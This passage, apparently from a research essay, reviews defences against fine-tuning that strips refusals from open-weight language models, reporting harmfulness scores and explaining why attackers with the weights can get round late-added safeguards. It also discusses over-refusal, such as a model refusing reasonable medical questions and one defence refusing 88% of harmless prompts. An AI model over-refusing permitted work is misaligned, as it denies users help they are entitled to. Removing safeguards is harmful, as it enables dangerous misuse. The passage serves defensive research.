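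For every model, at least one attack met both criteria. The worst attack on each model gave a harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B with published defences. TAR helped most, lowering the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76, but the model with TAR had an ability score of 0.18 before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the unprotected model. Some of that drop came from the model ignoring the required answer format, but most came from wrong answers.

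Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to each of three models. Four of the defences, including one designed to make models degrade under harmful training, left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the unprotected level in both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others reduced the Llama models' abilities to a fraction of their original level but did not prevent harmful answers. The seventh, TAR, lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 in one model and had no effect in the other two. They did not test SEAM, so the evidence against it comes mainly from Kuo and colleagues.

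Some defences helped against mild tampering, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. After Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster for this case, harmfulness in Qwen3-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Slowing the removal of a model's refusals may therefore protect people who weaken them by accident, even if it does not stop a determined attacker.

### Why a late safeguard leaves a way back

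All of these designs add protection to a model that already has its capabilities. Before safety training, the developer had weights with the same capabilities and few refusals, so someone trying to remove the safeguards only needs to reach weights that behave like those. A safeguard can make reaching them slower or riskier, but not impossible. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining avoids this problem for that knowledge, because no earlier version of the model had it.

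An untested proposal, from a forum post that the site's moderation rejected, is to build values into each new capability as a model learns it. After every stage of learning, a consolidation stage would replay and retrain the values together with the new skills, until removing the values would damage the skills.

The post cites evidence that safety and capability already overlap inside models as a reason for encouragement. But Wei and colleagues could still remove most of a model's refusals by altering the small part that only refusal used. To prevent this, consolidation would have to leave no such part, and nobody has shown how to check for that.

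### Objections and replies

The most practical objection is that a safeguard against harmful fine-tuning may also interfere with legitimate fine-tuning. SEAM did well in Wang and colleagues' tests. After ordinary fine-tuning, the protected model scored 94.4% on film-review sentiment and 17.3% on maths problems, compared with 94.0% and 18.8% for the original. They also trained it on 2,000 sensitive but harmless prompts, which might be expected to trigger the safeguard by mistake. Its unnecessary refusals fell from 16% to 8%, and it kept its abilities. TAR's results show that other safeguards can have much larger drawbacks. A harder test would be fine-tuning on data closer to an attacker's, such as abusive text used to train a moderation filter.

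A more serious worry is that the same protection would preserve mistakes. Suppose a developer releases a model that refuses reasonable medical questions. If refusal is load-bearing, hospitals can't correct this without damaging the model. The developer could keep an unprotected copy, correct that and release a new version, but this leaves everyone else dependent on the developer. That would not work for values taught throughout training, because no unprotected copy would exist. The forum post's author raises this problem too and leaves it open. Such a safeguard makes sense only for behaviour that the developer is very unlikely to want to change, such as refusing to help with biological weapons. It makes much less sense for general caution.

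SEAM sets a trap rather than making a capability depend on the value. Maths does not use refusal, and the developer has only arranged for one kind of training to damage both. An attacker with a copy of the weights can keep trying methods in private until one avoids the trap. The distinction doesn't matter to an attacker who triggers the trap, since they lose capability either way, but the independent tests suggest that traps cover only the methods their designers considered.

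Refusal is a poor candidate for real dependence, since it is hard to think of a task that a model does better because it declines other tasks. Some forms of honesty look more promising. A model that no longer admits ignorance will make up facts, which most users want to avoid, whatever they think of refusals. Ferrando and colleagues found that the signal for unfamiliar entities in Gemma 2 also helps control how the model recalls facts, so damaging the signal might affect recall as well. It would be useful to measure $\rho$ for such behaviour, with factual reliability as the capability.

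### Confining safety to a few parameters

Some researchers pursue nearly the opposite aim. *SafeEvo* restricts safety training to a small circuit to disturb other skills as little as possible, and HARC likewise changes the model mainly along two directions. Developers have good reason to limit this disturbance, because users notice when safety training makes a model worse at maths.

But a change that barely affects other skills may also be easy to reverse without affecting them. Chua and colleagues give this explanation for why harmful fine-tuning undid HARC so quickly, after about 160 examples. In the same test, a method that alters activations more broadly lasted until about 400 examples. The fine-tuning did not undo another method, RepBend, but RepBend had already made the model refuse 88% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

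Three methods on one model are not enough to establish a general trade-off, and TAR shows that widespread damage does not guarantee durability. Confining safety to a few parameters may be the better choice for a model that stays on the developer's servers, since users cannot edit the weights. If anyone can download the model, there is little reason to expect that a small change which was harmless to add will be hard to remove.
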